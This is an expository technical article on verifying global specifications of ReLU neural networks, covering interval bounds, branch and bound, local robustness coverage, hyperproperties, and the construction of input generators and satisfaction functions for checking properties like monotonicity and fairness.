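# Global specifications for neural networks: robustness, monotonicity, Lipschitz bounds and fairness as hyperproperties

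## Neural network verification and properties that compare several runs

Neural network verification belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs mathematically. Testing checks a network for mistakes on many individual inputs, whereas verification tries to prove that the network behaves acceptably on every input in a set, usually an infinite one. Most existing proofs cover small regions of the input space, such as all the images that differ slightly from one photograph. A global specification covers the whole input domain, for instance by requiring that a house-price model never lower its estimate when the floor area grows. Most global specifications compare the network's behaviour on two or more inputs, and computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties.

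Testing can miss a failure even on a small problem. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten eight that a seemingly robust network classifies correctly. They let an attack algorithm change every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran it for 200 steps from 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a two.

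### ReLU networks

A neural network computes a function from one list of numbers to another in layers. Each layer applies an affine map, multiplying its inputs by fixed weights and adding constants, and then applies a non-linear function to each result. Verification research most often uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. With this function, layer i turns the vector xᵢ₋₁ into xᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where training has set the weights Wᵢ and the constants bᵢ. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU. A classifier has one output per class and assigns the input to the class with the largest output.

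A very small network will serve as the running example:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

The first layer multiplies x by 1 and by −1 and applies a ReLU to each product. The second layer adds the two results, so the network computes the absolute value |x|. For example, the two ReLUs give 0.5 and 0 for x = 0.5, and 0 and 0.5 for x = −0.5, so the output is 0.5 in both cases. The outputs fill the interval [0, 1] exactly. This range is easy to see, so the network is a convenient test case for methods that have to compute it.

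### What a verifier answers

Verifying a network N means checking whether the output N(x) lies in a set Y for every input x in a set X. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition. The example network satisfies N(x) ≤ 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. If the limit were 0.9, x = 1 would be a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition.

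In the field's annual competition, each instance consists of a network, a precondition with a postcondition, and a time limit (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool can report that the property holds, report a violation, or run out of time. A timeout is not evidence for or against the property. In 2025, a correct verdict earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong verdict lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reported a violation, since a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it.

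A verifier is sound if it never reports a violated property as proved, so even one that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) defines both terms slightly differently. There, a sound verifier's reports of violation must also be correct, and a complete verifier is one that terminates.

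Verifiers described as sound usually prove properties of the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of the floating-point operations used to run them. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to fool verifiers, the result doesn't show that ordinary proofs are usually wrong. However, a proof about the mathematical function needs a further argument before it covers the deployed system.

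### Interval bounds

Verifiers cannot check infinitely many inputs one at a time, so they pass whole sets of inputs through the network. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with an interval for each input coordinate and computes, layer by layer, an interval for each neuron that is certain to contain every value the neuron can take.

An affine map with weights W and bias b takes an interval with centre μ and radius r to one with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new one. Gowal and colleagues point out that the whole computation takes about as much computing as running the network twice.

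In the example network, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], and each ReLU maps that interval to [0, 1]. Adding the two resulting intervals gives [0, 2], which is a correct bound but twice as wide as the true range, [0, 1]. The addition loosens the bound because interval arithmetic does not track that both values come from the same x. An output of 2 would require both ReLUs to output 1, so x would have to equal both 1 and −1. In a simpler example from Albarghouthi, x lies in [0, 1] and interval arithmetic bounds x + (−x) by [−1, 1], although the sum is always 0.

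So interval bounds cannot settle whether N(x) ≤ 1.5, because they allow an output of 2 even though no input produces it. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a reported violation that does not exist a false alarm. How loose the bounds are depends heavily on the network. Gowal and colleagues trained networks against their own interval bounds, which made the bounds much tighter. On handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the share of test images with a wrong or unproved classification fell to 2.23%, from a previous best of 3.67%. This method does not help with verifying a network that someone else has already trained in the ordinary way.

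### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound is the standard remedy. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. It usually splits on one ReLU, with one case for inputs that make its argument non-negative and another for inputs that make it negative. The ReLU is then the identity in the first case and the constant 0 in the second, so it no longer introduces error.

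In the example network the first ReLU receives x itself, so the split simply cuts the domain at 0. The intervals come out as follows (the second case keeps the endpoint 0, which does no harm):

| Quantity | No split | x ≥ 0 | x < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| −x | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
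| N(x) | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The two cases cover the whole domain, and the output stays within [0, 1] in both. One split is therefore enough to find the exact range and prove N(x) ≤ 1.5.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier uses its bounds to compute a worst-case margin, here 1.5 minus the upper bound on N(x). A positive margin proves the property for that case, while a case with a negative margin goes back into a queue for further splitting. In the example, the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 before the split, so the verifier can't yet decide, and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in each case after it. Once a case fixes the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is affine on that case and a linear solver can decide it exactly. Ren and colleagues recorded the case trees of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier,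 on five image classifiers and found that the margin held steady or rose in at least 96.6% of the steps from a case to one of its subcases.

Splitting a problem into the two phases of each ReLU makes a method with loose bounds complete, but a network with K ReLUs has up to 2ᴷ combinations of signs to check. *Reluplex* (2017), an early complete solver for ReLU networks, could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods and was tested on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as also being a form of branch and bound, because it splits on ReLU phases. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines the same kind of splitting with linear bounds that are tighter than intervals.

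### Local robustness

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. It needs a measure of how far apart two inputs are, and the usual one is the L-infinity distance, the largest difference in any single coordinate. Two images are within 0.1 of each other if no pixel differs by more than 0.1, though all of them may differ by that much at once. A classifier is locally robust at a fixed input x₀, with radius δ, if

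for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, class(N(x)) = class(N(x₀)).

The inputs within L-infinity distance δ (often written ε) of x₀ form a box with one interval per coordinate, and interval propagation starts from this box. The verifier has to show that the score of x₀'s class stays above every other score throughout the box.

Suppose the example network classifies inputs as "far from zero" when N(x) ≥ 0.5 and "near zero" otherwise. At x₀ = 0.8 with δ = 0.2, the box is [0.6, 1]. Interval bounds put N(x) in [0.6, 1], which proves local robustness without any split. With δ = 0.4, the box contains x = 0.4, which is a counterexample because it falls in the other class.

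The definition involves two inputs, but x₀ is a constant. Its class is known before the verifier starts, so one run of the network on x is enough to decide whether x is a counterexample. Boetius and Leue stress this because it no longer holds when x₀ may also range over the whole domain. There is then no known class to compare with, so only a pair of inputs can show a violation.

### Properties and hyperproperties

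The same distinction arose earlier in computer security. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a run of a system as a trace, which is a sequence of states, and the system as the set of all its traces. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and a system T satisfies P if every trace of T belongs to P (T ⊆ P). For example, a rule might forbid a program from ever sending data over the network after reading a file. An auditor can tell whether a run broke this rule from that run's log alone.

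Non-interference, by contrast, requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. If a log records that a low-clearance user saw the number 7, an auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether the 7 depended on high-clearance commands. The auditor needs a second run without those commands to check whether the user still sees a 7.

Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. Each set of traces represents an acceptable system, so a system T satisfies the hyperproperty H if T ∈ H. Ordinary properties are a special case. Some hyperproperties cannot be checked by comparing runs two at a time, such as the requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay under a second. No finite collection of slow runs can refute this requirement, because enough fast runs elsewhere could bring the mean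 down.

A narrower class, the k-safety hyperproperties, is the useful one for verification. If a system violates a k-safety hyperproperty, k or fewer of its runs are always enough to show it, and no further runs can undo the violation. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate larger k with a secret split into k shares, where a system may output single shares but must never output all k across its runs. For a 2-safety hyperproperty, a single pair of runs is enough for a counterexample.

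### From runs to inputs

These ideas also apply to neural networks, where they become simpler. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines a network's trace as the sequence of values that enter and leave each layer. In a deterministic network, each input produces exactly one trace, so statements about all traces, or all pairs of traces, become statements about all inputs, or all pairs of inputs. This may not hold for networks that draw random numbers while they run. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, so the infinite traces that much of the security theory deals with don't arise.

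Monotonicity is a simple 2-safety property of this kind. Its non-decreasing form requires that N(x) ≤ N(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. The example network violates it because N(−1) = 1 and N(0) = 0. Neither run violates monotonicity by itself. For example, a network that outputs 1 everywhere also gives 1 at x = −1, and it is monotone.

A verifier that handles one run at a time can still check properties of pairs of runs through self-composition. In its original setting, self-composition runs a program P and then a copy P′ with renamed variables. Non-interference then becomes the property of the single program P;P′ that if the public variables of the two copies agree at the start, they agree at the end, whatever the secret variables contained. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any k-safety hyperproperty of a system corresponds in this way to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system side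 by side.

For a network, Athavale and colleagues describe this as duplicating the graph. Two copies of the example network form a product network with four ReLUs, which takes the pair (x, x′) and returns (|x|, |x′|). The counterexample to monotonicity is now the single input (−1, 0). The condition x ≤ x′ cuts a triangle out of the square of possible pairs, but many verifiers expect a box. Small auxiliary networks can remove this mismatch exactly. Doubling the network also raises the maximum number of sign combinations from 2ᴷ to 2²ᴷ, and separate intervals for the two copies don't capture how close x and x′ were, which is why specialised methods bound the difference between the runs directly.

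## What guarantees around known inputs leave uncovered

Proofs of local robustness at every training input cover only the boxes around those inputs. For example, the example network N again classifies x as "far from zero" when N(x) ≥ 0.5. If the training inputs are −0.8, 0 and 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the network is locally robust at all three. The boxes [−1, −0.6], [−0.2, 0.2] and [0.6, 1] cover 60% of the domain, but an input of 0.45 falls in none of them. Another network could agree with N on all three boxes, and so be locally robust at the same inputs, yet return any value at 0.45.

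### Volume

With a single input coordinate, three boxes go a long way. In higher dimensions the covered share collapses. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so each image is a point in the 784-dimensional unit cube. A box of radius 0.1 has sides of at most 0.2, and all the boxes together have a volume of at most

60,000 × 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁴,

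or about 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the cube. The true figure is smaller still, because boxes stick out of the cube wherever a pixel is close to black or white.

Larger boxes don't solve the problem. To fill the cube, 60,000 boxes would need sides of at least 60,000^(−1/784) ≈ 0.986, or a radius of about 0.49. At radius 0.5, every box contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. A network that was locally robust at this radius around every training image would therefore have to put all of them in the same class.

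Still, volume alone is a poor measure of coverage, because handwritten digits fill only a thin part of the cube. An image drawn uniformly from the cube has 784 unrelated pixel values and looks like static. The boxes could therefore miss almost all of the cube and still contain nearly every digit that anyone will write. Whether they do depends on how far a new digit lies from the nearest training image.

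### Distances between real images

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. For every digit, the distance between even the two closest images was well over 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. The certified neighbourhoods of training images covered 0% of the test images.

A better verifier would not close this gap. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, a follow-up by Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes a handwritten 1 whose nearest training image of the same digit is 0.5294 away. An adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies, is only 0.2 away. A box around the 1 large enough to reach that training image would contain the misclassified image, so no sound verifier could certify it. The paper also reports that boxes of radius 0.2 cover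 none of the MNIST test images.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found similar distances when they compared each MNIST test image with its nearest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart and most were much further, so boxes of radius 0.1 around these images don't touch.

The L-infinity distance partly explains these numbers. Moving a pen stroke by one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, which raises the distance to nearly 1 even though the digit looks the same. An adversarial change can alter every pixel slightly and stay within 0.1. Small boxes therefore model slight tampering reasonably well, but they are a bad model of how one person's 1 differs from another's.

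### Regions defined by active neurons

A neuron is active when its ReLU outputs a positive number. Two images of the same digit may be far apart in pixel space and still activate mostly the same neurons. Geng, Le and colleagues therefore defined regions by which neurons are active.

The pattern for one digit was mined by running all its training images through the network and counting how often each neuron was active. At an agreement level of 0.99, the pattern requires a neuron to be active if it was active for at least 99% of these images, and inactive if it was active for at most 1%. It places no requirement on the other neurons. An input follows the pattern if it meets every requirement.

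Mining produces only a candidate pattern. In the example network, the "far from zero" inputs 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 all activate the first ReLU and leave the second inactive. This pattern holds exactly when 0 < x ≤ 1, a much larger region than a small box. But it also contains x = 0.1, which the network classifies as "near zero", so a verifier would reject the pattern.

Geng and colleagues ran the check with Marabou, a solver that handles linear constraints together with ReLUs. Marabou searches for an input that follows the pattern but gets a different class. The pattern already fixes the ReLU phase of each required neuron, so the solver doesn't have to split on those neurons and the search is smaller.

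On a network with four layers of 256 neurons, Marabou proved that every input in the whole cube that follows the 0.99 pattern for digit 1 is classified as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of that digit, 959 follow the pattern. This is the 84% coverage that the paper advertises, and digit 1 is the only digit for which it reports a proof over the whole cube. The choice of agreement level matters a great deal, as the counts on the 10,000 test images show:

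| Agreement level | Images of 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | Other digits that follow it | All images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

A lower level places requirements on more neurons. This improves precision, because fewer wrong digits match the pattern, but lowers recall, the share of the right digit's examples that match it. At level 1.00, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any two digits, an input that followed both patterns. At 0.99, they proved that no such input exists.

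They also combined patterns with boxes. For seven MNIST images, the competition's benchmarks had known counterexamples within 0.05. When they restricted the verifier to inputs that also followed the 0.99 pattern, all seven images were robust at 0.05 and six at 0.3. The old counterexamples still exist outside the pattern, so an attacker can use them unless the deployed system also rejects inputs that don't follow it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same method certified three of seven images at radius 0.12, and only at the strict level of 0.90.

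Verifying a pattern proves how the network classifies the inputs that follow it. It does not prove that a human would see a 1 in every one of those inputs, and some of them may be noise.

### Smaller patterns, larger regions

Many of the required neurons are unnecessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues start from a verified pattern, free one neuron and call the verifier again. They leave the neuron free if the proof still succeeds, and restore the requirement if it fails or takes more than five minutes. They then try the next neuron. Freeing a neuron can only enlarge the region, so the final pattern covers at least as much as the original.

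For digits 0, 1 and 4, this cut the patterns from 712–751 neurons to 480–506 and raised coverage of the test images from 70–75% to 97–99%. (Digit 1 started at 70%, although the earlier paper reported 84%.) This took one verifier call per neuron, or over 700 for each digit. A variant that frees random groups of neurons needed 25 to 33 calls and covered about 93% of the images.

Geng, Wang and colleagues also measured coverage on the aircraft collision-avoidance network that Reluplex was built to check. This network has few enough inputs to map the region where it advises a weak left turn. In a head-on encounter, boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of that region, while a pattern mined from the entire region covered 26.36%. Removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%, so even the best pattern left about two thirds of the region without a proof. On VGG-19, a large image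 classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied, current tools could not verify the patterns.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Another approach is for the deployed system to run a local robustness check on each new input instead of relying on the training set, so that the certified box is always centred on the current input. This also protects against tampering. If an attacker has moved an image by at most δ and the check succeeds at the altered image, the original lies within the certified box and the network assigns it the same class.

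*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) pairs such checks with an extra output for inputs that fail them, so the network refuses to answer instead of giving an uncertain answer. In the example network with δ = 0.2, the check fails at x = 0.45 because the box [0.25, 0.65] crosses the boundary at 0.5.

The same approach can work for properties that compare distant inputs. Once the current input x is fixed, monotonicity only requires that N(x′) ≥ N(x) for all x′ ≥ x, which is a statement about one run. But the verifier may have to search a large part of the domain for every request.

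Time is the main obstacle for complete checks. In the experiments of Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, checking sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images one at a time took 13 hours on average. Checking images with similar activation patterns together reduced this to 5 hours, but a live system usually has to answer before a suitable batch has arrived. Certificates based on Lipschitz bounds need less computation and avoid the search. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates whose guarantees hold on average over inputs. The checking code also needs scrutiny, since Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that attackers could exploit earlier, unverified implementations.

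A successful check proves that the answer is stable. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, it does not prove that the answer is correct, and at run time there is no label to compare it with. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen et al., 2025) warns of a mismatch between what certificates can do and how people present and perceive them. Run-time checks also give the developer no guarantee before deployment, because nobody yet knows how many future inputs will fail them.

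### Statistical claims from a sample

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, observe that the share of test inputs with a certificate is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a new input from the same distribution would get one. Suppose a verifier certifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, then gives 95% confidence that the network would earn a certificate on at least 88.8% of images from the same source. If all 10,000 images pass, the share of images that would fail to earn a certificate is below about 0.03% with the same confidence. Both bounds require that the test images are independent draws and that the developer did not use them to train or select the network.

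This calculation does not depend on the number of pixels, so the collapse in volume does not affect it. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result of this type in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*. They draw an ε-net, a sample that includes a point from every sufficiently probable region in a chosen family, and run a local robustness check at each sampled point. The required sample size does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the learning algorithm.

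Some methods also replace the local proof with sampling. Mu and Lim draw random perturbations of an input and apply an exact binomial test to the errors. Finding 2 errors in 30 draws does not support the claim that the error rate is at most 1%. Establishing that claim at the usual 5% significance level would take 299 draws without an error. Random draws measure how common errors are inside the box, so they can easily miss a rare adversarial example. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with a probabilistic mode for problems where exact analysis is intractable. This mode uses conformal inference, which calibrates bounds on sample data so that they hold with a stated probability.

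All these guarantees depend on future inputs coming from the sampled distribution. If the example network's test inputs all come from [0.7, 1], a local check with δ = 0.1 succeeds on every one, however many the engineer draws. If the deployed network then receives inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, the same check fails on every one. The original estimate was correct, but only for the population it was sampled from. Mu and Lim make a similar point about MNIST, whose images represent the handwriting of American employees and high-school students. A certificate rate for those writers may not hold in a country where people cross their sevens.

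With an average failure rate of 0.03%, the failures might all fall on applicants from one small group, or on inputs that an attacker can produce at will. Local robustness limits what an attacker can do by slightly altering a sampled input, but the statistical claim doesn't cover an attacker who chooses inputs freely.

### Noise and restricted domains

Global specifications cover every input, so they don't depend on a sample. One objection is that they cover too much, because most possible images are static that nobody will feed to a digit classifier, and the classifier's behaviour on them shouldn't matter.

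*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives evidence for the objection. Xie and colleagues used Marabou to check whether small MNIST classifiers always give their chosen class a high enough confidence score, as defined by their own formula. When they searched the whole input space, the counterexamples often looked like random noise, and they could not find one that resembled a digit from the dataset.

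Their remedy adds a second network to the specification. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. If g is the autoencoder, P the original requirement and r the permitted reconstruction error, the new specification is

for all x, if ‖x − g(x)‖∞ ≤ r, then P(x, N(x)).

A verifier can treat N and g as one larger network. With this condition, the counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show look more like digits, which makes them more useful for finding faults.

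Even with this condition, Marabou found counterexamples to the restricted confidence property for every classifier tested, on digits and on traffic signs. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy it. They did prove that whenever a separate detector recognises a certain sign, all their traffic-sign classifiers name that sign too. They suspect that the low image resolution made this possible. The networks were also tiny. In the autoencoder experiments, the classifier and the autoencoder each had one hidden layer of 10 neurons, and the digits were shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels.

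Such a proof also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. If the autoencoder reconstructs a genuine but unusual digit badly, the specification excludes that digit without warning. With 10 hidden neurons, its outputs lie on a surface of at most ten dimensions in a 196-dimensional space, and the specification covers only inputs close to that surface. Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks don't fail on the same inputs.

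*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the relevant inputs with a generative program. The method samples inputs from this program and measures the classifier's margins under random perturbations. For some samples, it also runs a more computationally intensive estimate of the local failure risk. It then fits a linear model that predicts this risk from the margins and combines the predictions into a global robustness curve. The resulting estimate covers only inputs that the program generates, so it may not apply to real inputs if the program is unrealistic.

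The objection about noise matters less when a proof succeeds. A network that satisfies a requirement on the whole cube also satisfies it on real images, so nobody has to define which images are real. A counterexample made of static is harder to interpret, because the network might still behave well on every real input. Such counterexamples are common with images but less so with a house-price model that takes floor area, age and number of rooms, because most combinations of those values describe a possible house and a few written constraints can exclude the rest.

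## Writing a global specification with auxiliary networks

Suppose a house-price model must give similar prices to any two houses with nearly the same measurements. Most verifiers can't check this directly. The condition on the prices involves two runs of the model, and the pairs of houses to compare don't fill a box, because the second house must be close to the first.

Boetius and Leue give a general method for expressing such requirements in a form that ordinary verifiers can check. An engineer builds two small auxiliary networks by hand. The input generator turns a box of numbers into the inputs to compare. The satisfaction function takes those inputs and the resulting outputs and returns a number that is non-negative exactly when they meet the requirement. The engineer connects both to copies of the original network, forming one larger network that takes the box as its input set and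 outputs a single number. The requirement holds if and only if this number is never negative on the box. Earlier researchers used self-composition to verify global robustness and fairness, but only for one specification at a time.

### Inputs to compare and outputs to accept

Let N be a network that takes n numbers and returns m. Boetius and Leue define a hyperproperty over v runs by two sets:

- The input set X contains every tuple (x₁, …, x_v) of inputs that the requirement compares. Each xᵢ is a whole input, such as all the measurements of one house.
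- The output set Y contains every combination (x₁, …, x_v, y₁, …, y_v) of inputs and outputs that the requirement accepts.

The network satisfies the hyperproperty if

for all (x₁, …, x_v) in X, (x₁, …, x_v, N(x₁), …, N(x_v)) is in Y.

With v = 1 and a set Y that ignores the input, this is the familiar precondition and postcondition.

One requirement for the example network is that inputs within 0.1 of each other give outputs within ε of each other. Here v = 2. The input set contains all pairs (x, x′) from [−1, 1] with |x − x′| ≤ 0.1, and the output set contains all tuples (x, x′, y, y′) with |y − y′| ≤ ε.

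The input set has to contain tuples because closeness is a relation between two inputs. Each of x and x′ can be any number in [−1, 1], so two separate input sets would also allow the pair (−1, 1), whose members are not close.

The output set has to include the inputs because some requirements allow the outputs to differ more when the inputs are further apart. For example, a Lipschitz bound with K = 1 allows outputs to differ by 0.3 if the inputs differ by 0.5, but not if the inputs differ by 0.1.

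This definition is narrower than Clarkson and Schneider's. A violation always consists of v inputs and the outputs they produce, so every requirement of this form is a k-safety hyperproperty with k = v.

### Comparing numbers with ReLUs

The auxiliary networks mostly have to find the larger or smaller of two numbers, which a ReLU can do exactly. The larger is max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. If a is at least b, the ReLU returns a − b and the sum is a. Otherwise, it returns 0 and the sum is b. The smaller is min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

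Clipping a number z to an interval [l, u] means replacing z with l if z is below l and with u if z is above u. The result is min(max(z, l), u).

| Function | Built from ReLUs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | ReLU(a − b) + b | max(3, 5) = 0 + 5 = 5 |
| min(a, b) | b − ReLU(b − a) | min(3, 5) = 5 − 2 = 3 |
| absolute value of a | ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) | for a = −3: 0 + 3 = 3 |
| z clipped to [l, u] | u − ReLU(u − l − ReLU(z − l)) | 1.1 clipped to [−1, 1]: 1 − ReLU(2 − 2.1) = 1 |

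The third row is the example network itself. To compute the maximum of more than two numbers, the engineer nests the construction, as in max(a, max(b, c)). This also gives the L-infinity distance, which is a maximum of absolute values.

Boetius and Leue swap the minimum and the maximum when they describe clipping. As described, the network would compute max(min(z, l), u), which equals u for every z. The table gives the correct formula.

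Some of these constructions carry a value past a ReLU unchanged, such as b in max(a, b). Boetius and Leue allow this by defining networks as computational graphs, in which a value can skip layers. In a strictly layered network, the engineer can instead use the identity b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which adds two ReLUs.

### The input generator

The input generator G takes a list of numbers w from a bounded box B and returns a tuple of v inputs. As w ranges over B, the tuples that G returns must make up exactly the input set X.

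Boetius and Leue stress that nobody trains the auxiliary networks and that they approximate nothing, whereas people usually train a neural network to approximate a relationship they can't write down. An approximate generator could leave out some pairs in X, and the verifier could then report a proof even though one of the missing pairs violates the requirement. It could also produce pairs outside X, which could lead the verifier to report counterexamples that the requirement doesn't rule out.

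For inputs within a distance δ of each other, the generator takes an input x from the domain and a shift t, with every coordinate of t in [−δ, δ]. It returns

G(x, t) = (x, clip(x + t)),

where clip restricts each coordinate to the domain. In the example network, x = 1 and t = 0.1 would give a second input of 1.1 without the clipping, which lies outside [−1, 1]. In an image classifier, the same omission would produce pixels brighter than white, and the verifier might report a violation on an image that cannot exist.

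This generator returns exactly the pairs of inputs in the domain that are within δ of each other. Every pair it returns is close enough because x is already in the domain, so clipping x + t cannot move it farther from x. It also returns every close pair. If x and x′ are in the domain and within δ of each other, taking t = x′ − x gives x + t = x′, which clipping leaves unchanged.

An engineer could avoid building a generator by letting x and x′ range over the whole domain and putting the distance condition in the output set, which would then accept any pair that is too far apart. This is correct but wasteful, because the verifier would also have to show that all those distant pairs don't matter. In the example, the pairs within 0.1 of each other make up only 9.75% of the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. For a network with five inputs on the same interval, they make up less than one in 100,000.

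However, some input sets have no generator. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot map one box to two separate pieces. Suppose a requirement concerns numbers x and x′ in [−1, 1] that are at least 0.5 apart. The pairs with x < x′ and those with x > x′ form two triangles that don't touch, so the engineer has to write one hyperproperty for each triangle and verify both. Sets with curved edges are also difficult, because ReLUs produce only flat pieces. For example, a specification for pairs of points in the plane within a given straight-line distance of each other needs a verifier that can also handle squared terms.

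The box can have more or fewer dimensions than the tuple. For instance, a fairness generator can take one applicant and return several copies that differ only in a sensitive attribute.

### The satisfaction function

The satisfaction function S takes the v inputs and the v outputs and returns one number, which is at least 0 exactly when the combination belongs to the output set Y. For a single inequality, S is the amount by which the inequality holds. The requirement |y − y′| ≤ ε becomes

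S(x, x′, y, y′) = ε − |y − y′|.

If ε = 0.15 and the outputs differ by 0.1, S returns 0.05. If they differ by 0.2, it returns −0.05.

Requirements with several parts join them with "and" or "or". Two numbers are both non-negative exactly when their minimum is, so "and" becomes a minimum. At least one of them is non-negative exactly when their maximum is, so "or" becomes a maximum.

Suppose a lender's network gives each applicant a score for approval and a score for rejection, and two applicants must get the same decision. Call the first applicant's scores a and b, and the second's a′ and b′. Either approval wins for both, or rejection wins for both:

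(a ≥ b and a′ ≥ b′) or (b ≥ a and b′ ≥ a′).

The satisfaction function is therefore

S = max(min(a − b, a′ − b′), min(b − a, b′ − a′)).

If the two applicants' scores are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), the minima are 0.2 and −0.4, so S = 0.2 and the decisions agree. If the second applicant's scores are instead (0.45, 0.55), the minima are −0.1 and −0.4, so S = −0.1 and the pair is a counterexample.

Boetius and Leue cover the general case by first rewriting a formula in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "and"s, which makes the satisfaction function a maximum of minima. This shows that a suitable network exists, but the rewritten formula can be enormous. A requirement with 20 parts joined by "and", each offering two alternatives, expands into 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. The engineer can avoid this expansion by replacing each "or" in the original formula with a maximum and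 each "and" with a minimum, which takes 20 maxima and 19 minima.

Strict inequalities are an exception. No continuous function S can express a < b exactly, because the test S ≥ 0 also accepts the boundary, where a = b. This matters for formulas with "not", because the negation of a ≥ b is a < b. The boundary also matters for ties. If an applicant's two scores are equal, the function above treats the decision as agreeing with either approval or rejection. Boetius and Leue point out the same effect in their definition of "same class".

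An earlier paper, *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, extended verifiers to richer requirements, such as conservation of energy in a network that models a physical system. It replaces the condition with a convex relaxation, a looser version that is easier to check, so a proof may fail because the relaxation is too loose. A satisfaction function built from ReLUs encodes the condition exactly, although an incomplete verifier may still use loose bounds when it analyses those ReLUs.

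### The reduction theorem

The generator, the copies of N and the satisfaction function together form the composed network M. It takes a point w from the box B, and

M(w) = S(x₁, …, x_v, N(x₁), …, N(x_v)), where (x₁, …, x_v) = G(w).

Boetius and Leue prove directly from the definitions that N satisfies the hyperproperty if and only if M(w) ≥ 0 for every w in B.

Suppose first that N satisfies the hyperproperty, and take any w in B. The generator returns only tuples from X, so G(w) is in X. The tuple and its outputs therefore belong to Y, and S returns a non-negative number for them. Hence M(w) ≥ 0.

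For the other direction, suppose M is non-negative on the whole box B, and take any tuple in X. The generator returns every tuple in X, so some w in B produces this one. Since M(w) ≥ 0, the satisfaction function accepts the tuple with its outputs, so they belong to Y. The tuple was arbitrary, so N satisfies the hyperproperty.

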